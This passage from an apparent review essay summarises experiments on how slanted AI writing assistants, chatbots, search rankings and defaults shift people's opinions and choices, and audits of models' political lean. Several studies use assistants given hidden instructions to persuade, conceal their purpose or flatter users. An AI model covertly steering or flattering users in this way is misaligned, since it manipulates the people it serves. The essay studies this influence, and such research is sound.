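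About 30% of participants with an assistant in the standardized testing experiment accepted none of its words, and Dolan reports that their opinions shifted too. This is a problem for any explanation that depends on accepting text. These participants were not assigned to refuse suggestions, so they may differ from the rest, but the difference probably makes the shift look smaller. In the GPT-3 study, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less of its text, so a group that accepted nothing should include disproportionately many people who disagreed, and its average opinion should have been further from the assistant's. Williams-Ceci cautiously concludes that "mere exposure to the suggestions may be enough".

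Writers can reject an assistant's wording and still take up its idea. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) asked 19 people to write about social media with a slanted assistant, then interviewed them while replaying the session on screen. Many said that when they paused to think, a suggestion appeared and they began judging whether they agreed with it instead of working out what they wanted to say. "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading," said one. Another had meant to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted one criticism after another because the suggestions "weren't wrong". People then added examples from their own lives, which made the assistant's point feel like their own.

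Participants felt in control throughout because they could reject or rewrite any suggestion, but they couldn't choose which ideas the assistant showed them. Even those who resisted the suggestions were often responding to them. One participant who disliked the assistant's cheerful view of social media spent part of the session arguing against that view, and so wrote about the subjects the assistant had raised.

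Bhat and colleagues also reanalyzed 1,291 writing sessions from the GPT-3 study, sorting the suggestions and replies into 20 topics such as loneliness or keeping in touch with family. Addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of what its users wrote. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic made the odds that a person would write about it 3.97 times as high. When the researchers counted only the words people had typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high.

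These ratios probably exaggerate the assistant's influence, because it continued whatever the participant had begun. Someone who started a sentence about addiction was likely to see a suggestion about addiction. Bhat and colleagues accept that their analysis isn't strictly causal. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem, and it also suggests that the assistant influenced what people wrote about. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, and people with the favorable one wrote more about global connections. Both groups covered a narrower range of subjects than people who wrote alone.

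On average, participants took 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5% sooner than the control group. They spent at least an estimated 37 to 42 seconds of a four-minute session reading its suggestions.

These findings make social pressure the least likely explanation and biased scanning perhaps the most likely. Biased scanning would explain why people who accepted no suggestions also shifted, since they read the suggestions and often wrote about the same subjects. Self-perception could also explain their shift, but only if the suggestions tilted what they wrote themselves. Under self-perception, people who write against the assistant should move away from its position because they have just seen themselves argue the opposite, whereas under biased scanning they could still drift toward it if its arguments are the ones they remember. An experiment could test this by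 having some people rebut each suggestion. Williams-Ceci says the experiments so far weren't designed to identify the mechanism.

### Warnings that didn't help

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and explained it to others immediately afterwards. Neither the warning nor the explanation reduced the shift in attitudes. The researchers had expected both to help, as they should if people are swayed because they don't notice a slant.

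This is puzzling, because warnings work quite well against chatbots that argue openly. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans, some of whom saw a short notice before they talked with a chatbot that was trying to change their mind. The notice said that developers or users can prompt language models to persuade, and that the models may stress one side of an issue. It cut the change in people's views by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 59%). Telling people which side the chatbot would argue for had no clear additional effect.

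A notice's effect on persuasion depends on what it discloses. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 UK adults talked with a chatbot that promoted a policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a notice and by 13.1 points with a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated. Nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI, so the label gave them no new information. When a notice also revealed the chatbot's instructions, including the instruction to hide its purpose, support rose by 6.3 points.

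The warnings in the co-writing experiment may therefore have failed because of their wording. Science News compares the warning to the small print under a chatbot, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes", which sounds like the label that had no effect. But Williams-Ceci and Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* both describe telling people outright that the suggestions were biased, which is closer to the notices that worked.

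The experiment may also have been too small to detect a partial benefit. If the 1,097 participants were split evenly among four groups, each group had about 270. Given an effect of around d = 0.4 and a correlation of about 0.7 between earlier and later opinions, a comparison between two groups of that size would usually detect a warning that halved the effect, but would probably miss one that reduced it by a quarter.

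A warning may help only when people have something to argue against. Participants in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study who knew the chatbot's purpose said they had argued back more in their heads. A suggested half-sentence gives a writer little to argue against, especially if it is true and the writer more or less agrees with it. And if people are swayed by what they go on to write, a warning will work only if it changes what they write.

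Other studies have also found that people can know about an influence without resisting it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that detailed labels changed how people viewed a chatbot that flattered and agreed with them, but not how likely they were to follow its advice. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) gave people paragraphs that an ordinary assistant had drafted to express their political views. Writers edited these drafts only 23% of the time. In a follow-up, some had to click through notices saying, for example, that AI tends to make a person's political opinion seem more extreme. They edited no more than before and preferred the AI's version just as often. The study didn't measure whether the writers' own opinions changed.

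Williams-Ceci suspects that a warning has to appear next to each slanted suggestion to work. Naaman, another of the researchers, suggests a simpler precaution: that people write down some of their own thoughts before asking AI for help. If biased scanning is the right explanation, this should help, because the writer's own arguments would come to mind first. No one has yet tested this precaution in these experiments.

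### Objections and replies

The control group in the GPT-3 study had no assistant, so comparisons with it can't separate the effect of an assistant's slant from the effect of writing with any assistant. However, the two assistants moved people in opposite directions, which the mere presence of an assistant can't explain. Their users' later opinions differed by about d = 0.4, and since both groups had the same interface and the same interruptions, that difference must come from the slant. Ideally, some people would also have had a balanced assistant, which would show whether people are better off with one than with none.

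The researchers also waited until the end to ask participants what they had thought beforehand, because they worried that people who had just stated an opinion would feel committed to it. However, the assistants shifted even these recollections, by 14% of a standard deviation. This doesn't affect the main result, which compares randomly assigned groups, but it does affect the figures on who noticed the slant, which depend on sorting people by their earlier opinion. Someone the assistant had persuaded might wrongly remember having agreed with it all along. People who resisted would then be overrepresented among those counted as having disagreed with it, so the true share of opponents who noticed the slant may be below 30%. The later study avoided this problem by asking for opinions weeks in advance.

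Participants might have guessed the study's purpose and answered to please the researchers. Jakesch and colleagues reply that only about 14% mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions when asked what the study was about. Most were also unaware of the slant, which would have made it hard to comply with it deliberately. This answers the concern about deliberate compliance fairly well, but participants may still have wanted to be consistent. A person who has just written five sentences in praise of social media may feel awkward about criticizing it in a survey a minute later, whatever they privately think. Adding unrelated questions, as Williams-Ceci and colleagues did, reduces this concern, but a survey some weeks later would be a better test.

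Neither study included such a survey. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) found that nearly all experiments in this field had measured opinions immediately. The effect of open persuasion seems to keep fading after the first month. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports an effect of 12.9 percentage points straight after a conversation and 1.9 points when the researchers contacted the same people 5 to 10 months later. In their ethics section, Jakesch and colleagues wrote that the shift they had caused was "likely transient" and no greater than the effect of ordinary advertising. They were explaining why the experiment had done its participants little harm, but the claim seems to conflict with their call to monitor the opinions built into language models. They answer that people use real assistants repeatedly and that millions of people use the same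 one.

The best evidence on how long such effects last comes from a pilot that Velez and colleagues ran before their main trial. Like the GPT-3 experiment, the pilot was about social media, but participants talked with the assistant instead of writing with it. The researchers paid 4,423 people to discuss social media with a chatbot that had one of two hidden instructions, which applied only when the subject came up. One version argued that social media is good for mental health, didn't volunteer any harms and steered web searches toward favorable sources. The balanced version gave both sides about equal weight.

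While the instructions were in place, the favorable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations relative to the balanced one. The difference was 0.10 three weeks later and between 0.06 and 0.08 over the following weeks. By nine weeks it had fallen to 0.03, which could easily be due to chance. Participants' wish to seem consistent can hardly explain an effect still detectable after three weeks, so at least some of them had really changed their minds for a time.

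In the GPT-3 study, the results for individual statements are less alarming than the average. Agreement with the statement closest to the question, that social media does more good than harm for people's mental health, changed by only 0.07. Most of the change was in beliefs about the harms. People became less likely to agree that heavy use hurts young people or that scientists think social media is harmful, and the belief about scientists was still about 0.1 lower eight weeks later. The false crime story in the experiment by Anand and colleagues similarly changed what people believed much more than what they wanted done. Velez and colleagues hadn't preregistered their pilot, so it deserves somewhat less weight than their main trial.

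Independent replications of the co-writing result are scarce. The two main studies share four authors, and *Reactive Writers* reuses the data from one of them. *When Stereotypes GTG* cites another experiment in which suggestions influenced opinions, especially when the suggestions were a paragraph long. If that holds up, assistants that draft entire letters might influence people more than the autocomplete in these studies. However, people who don't write any of the sentences themselves also have less chance to be persuaded by their own writing.

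All of these assistants were instructed to take a side, so the results are limited evidence about ordinary ones. Jakesch and colleagues expected most real assistants to have weaker opinions. In the experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, chatbots without such instructions had no detectable effect on policy views. An ordinary assistant's slant also may not favor either side. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), people who relied heavily on a language model to write about whether money buys happiness produced 69% more essays that took no position.

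### The same outcome as a persuasion trial

Both studies measured stated opinions, as persuasion trials do, and found effects of a similar size. Critics still often cite them to show that persuasion trials measure the wrong thing.

| Study | What participants encountered | Change in stated opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues | Slanted suggestions while writing one post | d = 0.19 to 0.22 |
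| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Slanted suggestions while writing one essay | Nearly 0.5 points on a 5-point scale |
| Velez and colleagues, pilot | A slanted chatbot on a subject they were paid to discuss | d = 0.17 |
| Velez and colleagues, main trial | One openly persuasive conversation | d = 0.36, or 0.49 points on a 5-point scale |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | One persuasive conversation, no notice | 12.6 points on a 100-point scale, before to after |
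| Velez and colleagues, main trial | Eight weeks of occasional asides | d = 0.034, or 0.05 points on a 5-point scale |

Half a point on a five-point scale is about 12% of its length, close to the 12.6 points in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study. The comparison is rough because the topics differ and they picked policies on which people had proved easy to persuade. Still, slanted suggestions seem to shift opinions about as much as an open argument does, or somewhat less.

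These experiments tested a new kind of exposure, in which people asked for help with writing and received a one-sided selection of ideas. The selection shifted their views, even though most of them didn't notice the bias.

The researchers chose the subject and paid people to write about it, so the results may not carry over to ordinary use. In the main trial by Velez and colleagues, people used their assistant for whatever they liked. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was meant to persuade never encountered the subject. Even those who did were persuaded far less than by an open conversation, perhaps because a passing remark is easy to ignore. Someone writing a letter, by contrast, stays on one subject for several minutes and has to decide what to say about it. The influence of a slanted writing assistant therefore depends on how often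 people use one to write about contested issues. About one in 17 Claude conversations in the US touches on politics. For chatbots, the share of political conversations is only an upper limit on how often people use them for such writing, and it doesn't count autocomplete in email and word processors.

Of the outcomes here, a persuasion trial would miss only the text people produced. That text shifted more than twice as far as their opinions did, and it is what a councillor reads when a resident sends a letter. *Reactive Writers* adds that an assistant can change which subjects come up in such a letter, which Bhat and colleagues compare to agenda-setting. They didn't ask people which problems they considered important, so the comparison is still a guess for writers. There is a little more evidence about readers. Röttger and colleagues found that AI-assisted text persuaded readers more when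 the AI had distorted the writer's opinion more, so a slant can affect people who never used the assistant.

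## Experiments on choices and priorities after biased advice

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, asked 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, to act as the mayor of a city and divide its remaining funds among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. Participants first set their own percentages, then submitted them to a chatbot for feedback, discussed them with it and entered a final budget. Hidden instructions made the chatbot liberal, conservative or neutral.

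A budget shows people's priorities better than a question about a single policy, because more money for one area means less for another. Democrats who talked with the conservative chatbot moved 5.7% of the budget out of education and 2.7% out of welfare, and added 5.5% to veterans and 3.0% to public safety. Republicans who talked with the liberal chatbot added 5.0% to education and 3.4% to welfare, taking most of it from public safety. Both groups moved about 8.4% of the money, or $840,000 in a fund of $10 million. These are changes from people's own first drafts, so some of them might have happened with any chatbot. But when Fisher and colleagues compared each slanted chatbot with the neutral one, separately for each party and spending area, 12 of the 16 differences were statistically significant.

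The same people also gave their opinions on two obscure topics before and after asking the chatbot about them. One was a topic usually popular with conservatives, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than an ordinary marriage, and the other was one usually popular with liberals, such as the Lacey Act of 1900, a wildlife law. On the liberal topics, the conservative chatbot roughly quadrupled the odds of a larger shift toward the conservative side, among both Democrats and Republicans. The liberal chatbot shifted opinions no further in the liberal direction than the neutral one did, apparently because the neutral one had already moved both parties that way. Everyone talked to a chatbot, so we can't tell whether the neutral one leaned liberal or people liked these policies once they learned about them.

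Party made less difference than one might expect. People moved toward the chatbot's position even when it opposed their side, but Aldahoul and colleagues found some resistance in that situation. In the defense-spending study by Wise and colleagues, resistance seemed to come from people with more extreme views. The city budget may have provoked less resistance because few people have a fixed opinion about what share of leftover funds veterans should get.

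Being aware of the slant didn't seem to help. When asked directly, 54% of those with a slanted chatbot said it was probably or definitely biased, and their answers had shifted about as much as other people's. The comparison included only about 50 people from each party who noticed the bias, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. There is also little evidence that knowing about AI protects people. Democrats who rated their knowledge of AI above average were less affected on the conservative topics, but most of the other tests found no clear difference. Fisher and colleagues present the result as a reason to try AI education, which seems premature, though they call it a hypothesis for further research.

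The analysis of the budget conversations is more useful to critics who worry about framing. The three chatbots used much the same persuasion techniques, such as appeals to values or to authority, but stressed different considerations. The conservative one talked more about security, and the liberal one more about fairness and equality. In terms of the weighted-sum model, they seem to have influenced the weights people gave these considerations. But the study can't isolate the effect of emphasis, because 48% of participants asked the chatbot for its opinion on the budget, and the chatbots also evaluated people's figures.

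The experiment by Fisher and colleagues is good evidence that a steered chatbot can change decisions as well as opinions. It doesn't show that a chatbot can change people's choices without changing their opinions, because both changed and they concerned different subjects. The researchers also used imaginary money and measured everything immediately.

### Verdicts without arguments

One of the first experiments with ChatGPT concerned moral advice (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023, *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*). Two weeks after the chatbot's release, the researchers asked it in several wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some answers argued for the sacrifice and some against. The researchers then showed one of these answers to each of 1,851 Americans and asked them to judge a version of the trolley problem. In the harder version,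 a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path.

Among participants who read advice from ChatGPT favoring the sacrifice, 63% said pushing the stranger was right, compared with 25% of those who read advice against it. Attributing the same advice to "a moral advisor" produced a somewhat larger gap, 72% against 17%. Afterwards, 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgment without any advice. They can't all have been right, because the judgments they said they would have made also depended on which advice they had read.

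A gap of 38 percentage points is far larger than anything in the persuasion trials, but it is probably inflated. The researchers analyzed only the 767 people who could later say who had advised them and what the advice was. They had planned this exclusion in advance, but it removes people who weren't paying attention, whom the advice presumably affected least. The gap also combines the effects of advice in both directions, since nobody judged the dilemma without advice. Also, few people have a settled view on whether to push a stranger off a bridge in such a dilemma.

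In a follow-up, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) used the bridge dilemma again but showed half of the participants only ChatGPT's verdict, without its arguments. Among participants who saw the arguments, 70% approved of pushing the stranger when ChatGPT advised it and 27% when it advised against it. Among those who saw only the verdict, the figures were 77% and 23%. The arguments made no detectable difference. The researchers suspect that people welcome any advice that gets them out of a painful choice and find reasons for it later.

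This is very different from the trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which chatbots were most persuasive when they supplied facts. It gives some support to the complaint that persuasion studies measure the wrong thing, since an adviser may sway a decision without giving any arguments. But the adviser still has to give a verdict. By the time of the follow-up, ChatGPT recognized the trolley problem and no longer took a side, so the researchers had to reuse its earlier answers.

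Later studies suggest that the effect extends to some other decisions but not all. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, found in two studies totaling 1,925 people that ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as an expert's. It had less influence on decisions based on negative emotions, and none when it recommended taking a smaller reward immediately. People who were especially afraid of making a wrong decision followed advice more, whether from an expert or from AI.

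*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that short conversations with a steered chatbot shifted people's moral judgments and that the shift had grown two weeks later, whereas almost every other effect in this field fades. The study had only 53 participants, so the result needs replication. The conversations didn't change how severely participants wanted to punish the behavior they were judging, which suggests that a change in moral judgment needn't carry over to a decision based on it.

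### Labels on a flattering adviser

Fisher and colleagues could only compare people who happened to notice a slant with people who didn't. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Lujain Ibrahim and her co-workers assigned warnings at random. Their 2,610 participants each described a real conflict with another person to a chatbot instructed to treat the user's behavior as reasonable and justified. Three groups saw a banner above the chat throughout. The first group's banner said only that the chatbot was an AI. The second group's added that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the third group's also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being. A control group saw no banner.

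The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The warnings about flattery reduced people's trust in the chatbot's morals by d = 0.16 to 0.18 and its perceived objectivity by d = 0.11, and made people less likely to say they would use it again. But the warnings didn't clearly change whether people thought they were in the right or intended to apologize or make amends.

The paper's title slightly overstates its results. People's belief that they were in the right fell by d = 0.08 with one warning and 0.09 with the other, nearly as much as perceived objectivity did. Either drop could be chance, but the confidence intervals extend to reductions of 0.19 and 0.20, so the researchers can't rule out a benefit of 0.15, the size they had said in advance they would care about. The evidence on making amends is firmer for the strongest warning, where the interval excludes any improvement above 0.09. Because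 everyone talked with the same flattering chatbot, we also can't tell from this experiment what proportion of its influence a warning removed.

Still, any benefit was much smaller than one might hope from such a plain warning. Warnings have worked better against chatbots that argue for a policy. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimated that revealing a chatbot's instructions reduced persuasion on all 60 issues they studied. Perhaps people can dispute the case for a policy but don't want to argue with someone who takes their side. People who saw the banners felt just as understood and cared for, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work through this feeling. The warnings in the co-writing experiments must have failed for a somewhat different reason, since those assistants often disagreed with the writer.

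### Search rankings and single answers

Before chatbots, the closest thing to an assistant with a hidden bias was a search engine. Epstein and Robertson (2015), in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact*, reported five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants said whom they would vote for before and after researching the candidates on a mock search engine. Everyone could open the same web pages, but some groups saw the pages that favored one candidate first. According to the paper's summary, biased rankings can shift the preferences of undecided voters "by 20% or more", and Epstein has publicly cited 80% for some demographic groups.

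These figures need unpacking. They use a measure called *vote manipulation power*, or VMP:

VMP = (x′ − x) ÷ x

Here x is the number of people in the groups with biased rankings who, before searching, preferred the candidate their rankings favored, and x′ is the number who did so afterwards. In the first experiment, that candidate's support rose from 8 people to 22 in one group and from 23 to 24 in the other, where the rankings favored the opponent. So x is 31, x′ is 46 and the VMP is 48%. But the net gain of 15 votes is only 22% of the 68 people in the two groups. The VMP is the percentage growth in support for the favored candidate, which is easy to mistake for the share of voters who changed their minds.

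Zweig, in *Watching the watchers*, makes a similar criticism of the most realistic experiment, which was conducted with voters in India just before a real election. The favored candidates gained 77 supporters on a base of 728, a VMP of 10.6%. As a share of everyone in each group, the gain was between 2% and 4%. The 20% figure leaves out people who abandoned the favored candidate after seeing the rankings, on the theory that a search company could identify such people and not show them the biased version. The 80% figure comes from one of many subgroups the researchers examined, and checking enough subgroups will usually produce a large number by chance.

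Zweig still thinks the effect is real and could matter in a close race, which seems right. A gain of 2% to 4% is well above what campaign contact achieves near a general election, although these voters answered immediately after an arranged research session. *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024) found that biased rankings predicted opinion change only among people who clicked through to an article, which suggests that people have to read the pages for the ranking to matter.

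Later work by Epstein's group is closer to the present question because it tested a single answer, which is what an assistant usually gives. In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022) showed Americans a balanced list of search results below a box stating that one of two Australian politicians was "the better candidate". The VMP was 38.6%, but preferences moved toward the favored candidate by less than a point on a scale from −5 to +5 (d = 0.26). This shift sounds much less alarming than the VMP and is close to the effect of the slanted writing assistant in the study by Jakesch and colleagues.

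In another experiment, an imitation of Amazon's voice assistant Alexa answered questions about two other Australian candidates. One slanted answer produced a VMP of 43.8%, four produced 59.5% and six produced 65.8%. When the second of six answers favored the other candidate, to disguise the slant, the VMP was still 50.0%. But participants rated their familiarity with the politicians close to 1 on average, on a scale from 1 to 10, and all they knew came from a biography of about 120 words. One answer said that the favored candidate wanted closer ties with the United States, while the opponent wanted more trade with Russia and China. An American with no other information could reasonably base a choice on that. These studies are therefore most informative about choices on which people know almost nothing.

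The experiments had conflicting results on whether noticing bias helps. When search results were biased, people who complained of bias moved further toward the favored candidate than those who didn't, but when a biased box appeared above balanced results, people who complained moved much less than those who didn't. Neither pattern is strong evidence about the effect of noticing bias, because people who read more closely are more likely both to notice a slant and to absorb the content.

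Search engines now often show AI-written summaries. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), summaries on four debated topics shifted people's attitudes, intentions and policy support toward the summary's position. Moving the summary from the middle of the page to the top increased its effect on attitudes but not on intentions or policy support. If prominence mainly affected choices, one would expect it to increase the effect on intentions and policy support instead.

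### Defaults on forms

The idea of latent persuasion borrows from research on defaults, where influence over choices is easiest to see. In the best-known example, *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine moving to a new state and deciding whether to be organ donors. The share who chose to be donors was 42% when they had to opt in, 82% when they had to opt out, and 79% when there was no default. Consent rates also differed between countries, from about 12% in Germany, where people had to opt in, to more than 99% in Austria, where they had to opt out.

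Johnson and Goldstein estimated that an opt-out default raised actual donation rates by about 16%, which is valuable but much smaller than the gap in recorded consent between Germany and Austria. Many Austrians had presumably never thought about whether to donate. A default can change someone's recorded choice without changing their opinion, or even without their knowing they had made a choice.

Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 studies of defaults in 2019 and found an average effect of d = 0.68, though the effects varied widely. Defaults had larger effects when people took them as a recommendation or as something they already had. This finding fits AI assistants reasonably well, since many people treat a suggested sentence as competent advice.

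Researchers in the wider field of *nudges*, small changes to how a choice is presented, disagreed in 2022 about how large the effects are. Stephanie Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 200 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.43. But journals prefer to publish studies that find an effect, so an average of published results tends to be too high. Maximilian Maier and colleagues corrected the same data for this and got d = 0.04, with an interval that included zero. In the same year, Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos compared published trials with the complete records of two American government "nudge units". The published nudges changed behavior by an average of 8.7 percentage points, while the units' nudges changed it by 1.4.

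This is a serious problem for citing nudge research in general as evidence of what assistants can do, but less of a problem for citing research on defaults. The corrected average combines defaults with reminders, labels and redesigned letters, and Maier and colleagues found the evidence inconclusive for the group of nudges that includes defaults. The nudge units' trials rarely changed a default. Defaults probably do have sizable effects, though the estimate of 0.68 may well be too high.

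The bigger difficulty with the analogy is that autocomplete is more like a recommendation than a default. A default takes effect if people do nothing, whereas a grey suggestion enters the text only if the writer accepts it. A complete draft is closer to a true default, because it goes to the council as it stands unless the resident changes it, and Röttger and colleagues found that most people left such drafts alone. Research on defaults may therefore be a better guide to what people send than to what they come to believe.

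### The missing test of agenda-setting

No published experiment seems to measure how important people consider public issues after they use a chatbot or read an AI news summary. The claim that assistants set their users' agendas therefore rests on analogy, chiefly with experiments in the 1980s that used altered newscasts. *The News with ChatGPT* compares news searches by GPT-4o with Google News and includes a survey experiment, but its stated subject is users' attitudes. *Use of AI as an integrated entity can help achieve communication goals* (University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications, 2026) describes new work on AI and agenda-setting that is purely conceptual.

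The closest experiment on priorities concerns personal values. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, had 200 Americans write advice for people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in a city where their partner doesn't want to live. Before writing about their second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were told to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any values. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text that set out the considerations. Afterwards everyone rated how much they resembled people with various values.

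Participants who had talked with a model gave more weight to personal goals relative to social ones than those who had only read (d = 0.37 to 0.51). All three models shifted priorities in nearly the same direction, mainly toward values such as achievement and power. Nobody had told the assistants to take a side, and this is the kind of influence the critics have in mind. But the effect had disappeared by the end of the next task, which took about six minutes. The conversations also lasted nearly four minutes longer than the reading, which might account for some of the difference. Rahman and colleagues didn't score which way people's advice leaned, so we don't know whether the shift in priorities changed what they recommended.

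Evidence on public issues comes from older technology. *Test of the Agenda Cueing Hypothesis in an Online News Aggregator* (2021) found that cues in a simulated news feed could change which issues people considered important. The hypothesis is that people take an issue's prominence as a sign that whoever selects the news thinks it matters. If so, an assistant would set agendas only to the extent that users take its choices as a sign of what it thinks matters, and someone who has asked for help with a letter about flats has little reason to take them that way.

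*Hey Google, What is in the News?* (2025) did measure issue importance, surveying 352 people in the Netherlands in October 2021. Each day for a week, people who got their news mainly from Google's voice assistant, Facebook or the public broadcaster's website listed the most important issues facing the country. Voice assistant users agreed with other people less than the other two groups did, the opposite of what one would expect if an assistant gave all its users the same agenda. However, participants had chosen their own news source, and in 2021 the assistant mostly passed on clips from different broadcasters. A proper test would randomly assign people to AI news summaries that emphasize different issues.

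## Audits of what assistants stress, omit and alter

Most of the slanted assistants in the experiments above had hidden instructions to take a side. The critics worry about ordinary assistants, so they need evidence that these are slanted too, in everyday tasks as well as on questionnaires, and in the same direction for many users. Audits can supply that evidence. But they only show what an assistant writes, not whether it affects anyone, and Aldahoul and colleagues detected no effect from slanted models that had no instructions to persuade.

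Auditors also have to decide what counts as a slant, which is hard because people disagree about what a neutral answer is. A resident who hates the new flats may find an even-handed letter about them too favourable. Most auditors therefore don't define neutrality, and instead compare, for example, a model's answers with those of voters, or an edited post with the original.

### Questionnaires and real conversations

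Aldahoul and colleagues asked the models they tested 46 policy questions from a large US survey and told them to answer as a voter would. Every model scored on the Democratic side of a scale that the researchers built from 60,000 people's answers. Across all models and issues, about half of the positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and only about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. The models looked more moderate when compared with members of Congress, but that comparison is less informative because a short description of a bill often doesn't reveal which party supports it.

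The lean was strongest on healthcare, government spending, climate and welfare, where a large majority of models were to the left of strong Democrats. On gun control, immigration and taxes, most models fell between strong Democrats and strong Republicans. The researchers' persuasion experiment covered those three topics and policing, so an experiment on healthcare or climate would be a harder test of the skeptics' view.

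Much of the lean seems to come from post-training, the stage where developers shape how the assistant behaves, whether or not they intended it. For three model families, the researchers compared the base version, which has only learned to continue text, with the version the developer had adjusted for chat. On their scale for the 2022 survey, the average strong Democrat scores about −3 and the average strong Republican about +4. Two of the base models scored within about a point of the center and the third scored −1.7, while the chat versions clustered around −2.75. The base models' scores near the center may not reflect moderate views, since these models gave a near-even mix of liberal and conservative answers, as a model with no consistent positions would.

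Few people ask an assistant to pretend to be a voter, so the researchers also took 1,019 political conversations from a collection of real ChatGPT exchanges and asked five other models the users' questions. Three more models then classified each answer as liberal, conservative or neutral. The table covers the 883 questions for which all three gave a valid classification.

| Model | Conservative | Neutral | Liberal | Liberal minus conservative |
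|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ChatGPT answers (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) | 6.5% | 80.8% | 12.8% | 6.3 points |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 13.4% | 66.2% | 20.4% | 7.1 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.1% | 79.4% | 16.6% | 12.5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8% | 79.6% | 17.6% | 14.8 points |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.9% | 76.2% | 20.9% | 18.0 points |
| Mistral Large 3 | 6.0% | 64.4% | 29.6% | 23.5 points |

All the models leaned liberal on balance, but most of their answers were neutral, which one wouldn't guess from the questionnaire. Grok's low figure in the last column is misleading because Grok gave the most conservative answers of any model, along with many liberal ones. It leaned conservative on war and surveillance and liberal on criminal justice.

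The judges are a weak point. They agreed only modestly (an average kappa of 0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The paper describes them as coming from laboratories with no model in the comparison, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral each supplied both a judge and a set of answers. If the judges lean liberal, they may have marked some liberal answers as neutral. The questions were real but oddly mixed, and 66 were requests for alternate histories about the Nazis.

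Audits also go out of date quickly. The old ChatGPT answers were the most balanced of the six sets. But *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) reports a Washington Post test in which ChatGPT gave left-leaning arguments more often than its rivals, while Gemini presented both sides. The two tests used different questions and versions of ChatGPT that were years apart, and either difference could explain why the results differ.

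### Edits that shift a post

An assistant can also alter what a person has already written. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested this with nine models from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families. They asked the models to turn short arguments into social media posts and to improve existing posts, on 13 contested topics such as abortion, nuclear energy and school uniforms. The requests were ordinary, such as to make a post more engaging. Standing instructions told the models to keep the user's voice and meaning.

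To score the results, the researchers built five classifiers for each topic. Each classifier converts a text into numbers that represent its meaning, then checks whether the text is closer to the average human text in favor or the average one against. The combined score runs from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor), and an edit's slant is the edited text's score minus the original's. The researchers found that the models tended to move posts from both sides in the same direction. If a model had only made posts more forceful, scores would have risen for posts in favor and fallen for posts against, and the average slant would have been about zero.

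With few exceptions, each model shifted the posts on each topic by more than chance would explain, for example toward gun control and against atheism. Gemma 3 12B moved posts on feminism toward support, whichever side the writer had taken. The researchers counted only edits that stayed on the writer's side, reasonably assuming that people would reject the rest. They got similar results when they counted all edits.

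Different model families leaned in much the same directions, so rival assistants wouldn't cancel each other out. Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest this is because the models learned from largely the same internet text. Aldahoul and colleagues found that the lean appears after that stage of training, so another possible cause is that developers adjust their models in similar ways.

Part of this slant may come from friendliness rather than politics. In the post-improvement test, Gemma's edits moved posts in favor of five of the six subjects, including both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. A tool that makes everything sound warmer would do the same. But friendliness can't be the whole explanation, because when the researchers added conservative viewpoints to the instructions, the slant in favor of abortion weakened and eventually reversed.

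They also asked each model to write a statement about every topic and compared the opinion in it with the slant of the model's edits. The correlation was 0.41, so a model's stated views account for only about 17% of the variation in how it slants other people's posts. The models wrote favorably about atheism, for example, but edited posts against it. An audit that only asks models for their opinions will therefore often be a poor guide to how they edit a user's draft.

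These scores also have limits. The classifiers put about 87% of the human posts on the correct side, and their scores reflect how recognizable a position is, not quite how strong it is, so a polished post may be easier to classify without being more extreme. No people took part, so we don't know whether writers would have noticed or accepted the changes, although Röttger and colleagues found that most writers leave AI drafts unedited. LinkedIn offered a tool of this kind for more than two years but has since withdrawn it.

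### Arguing on request and giving advice

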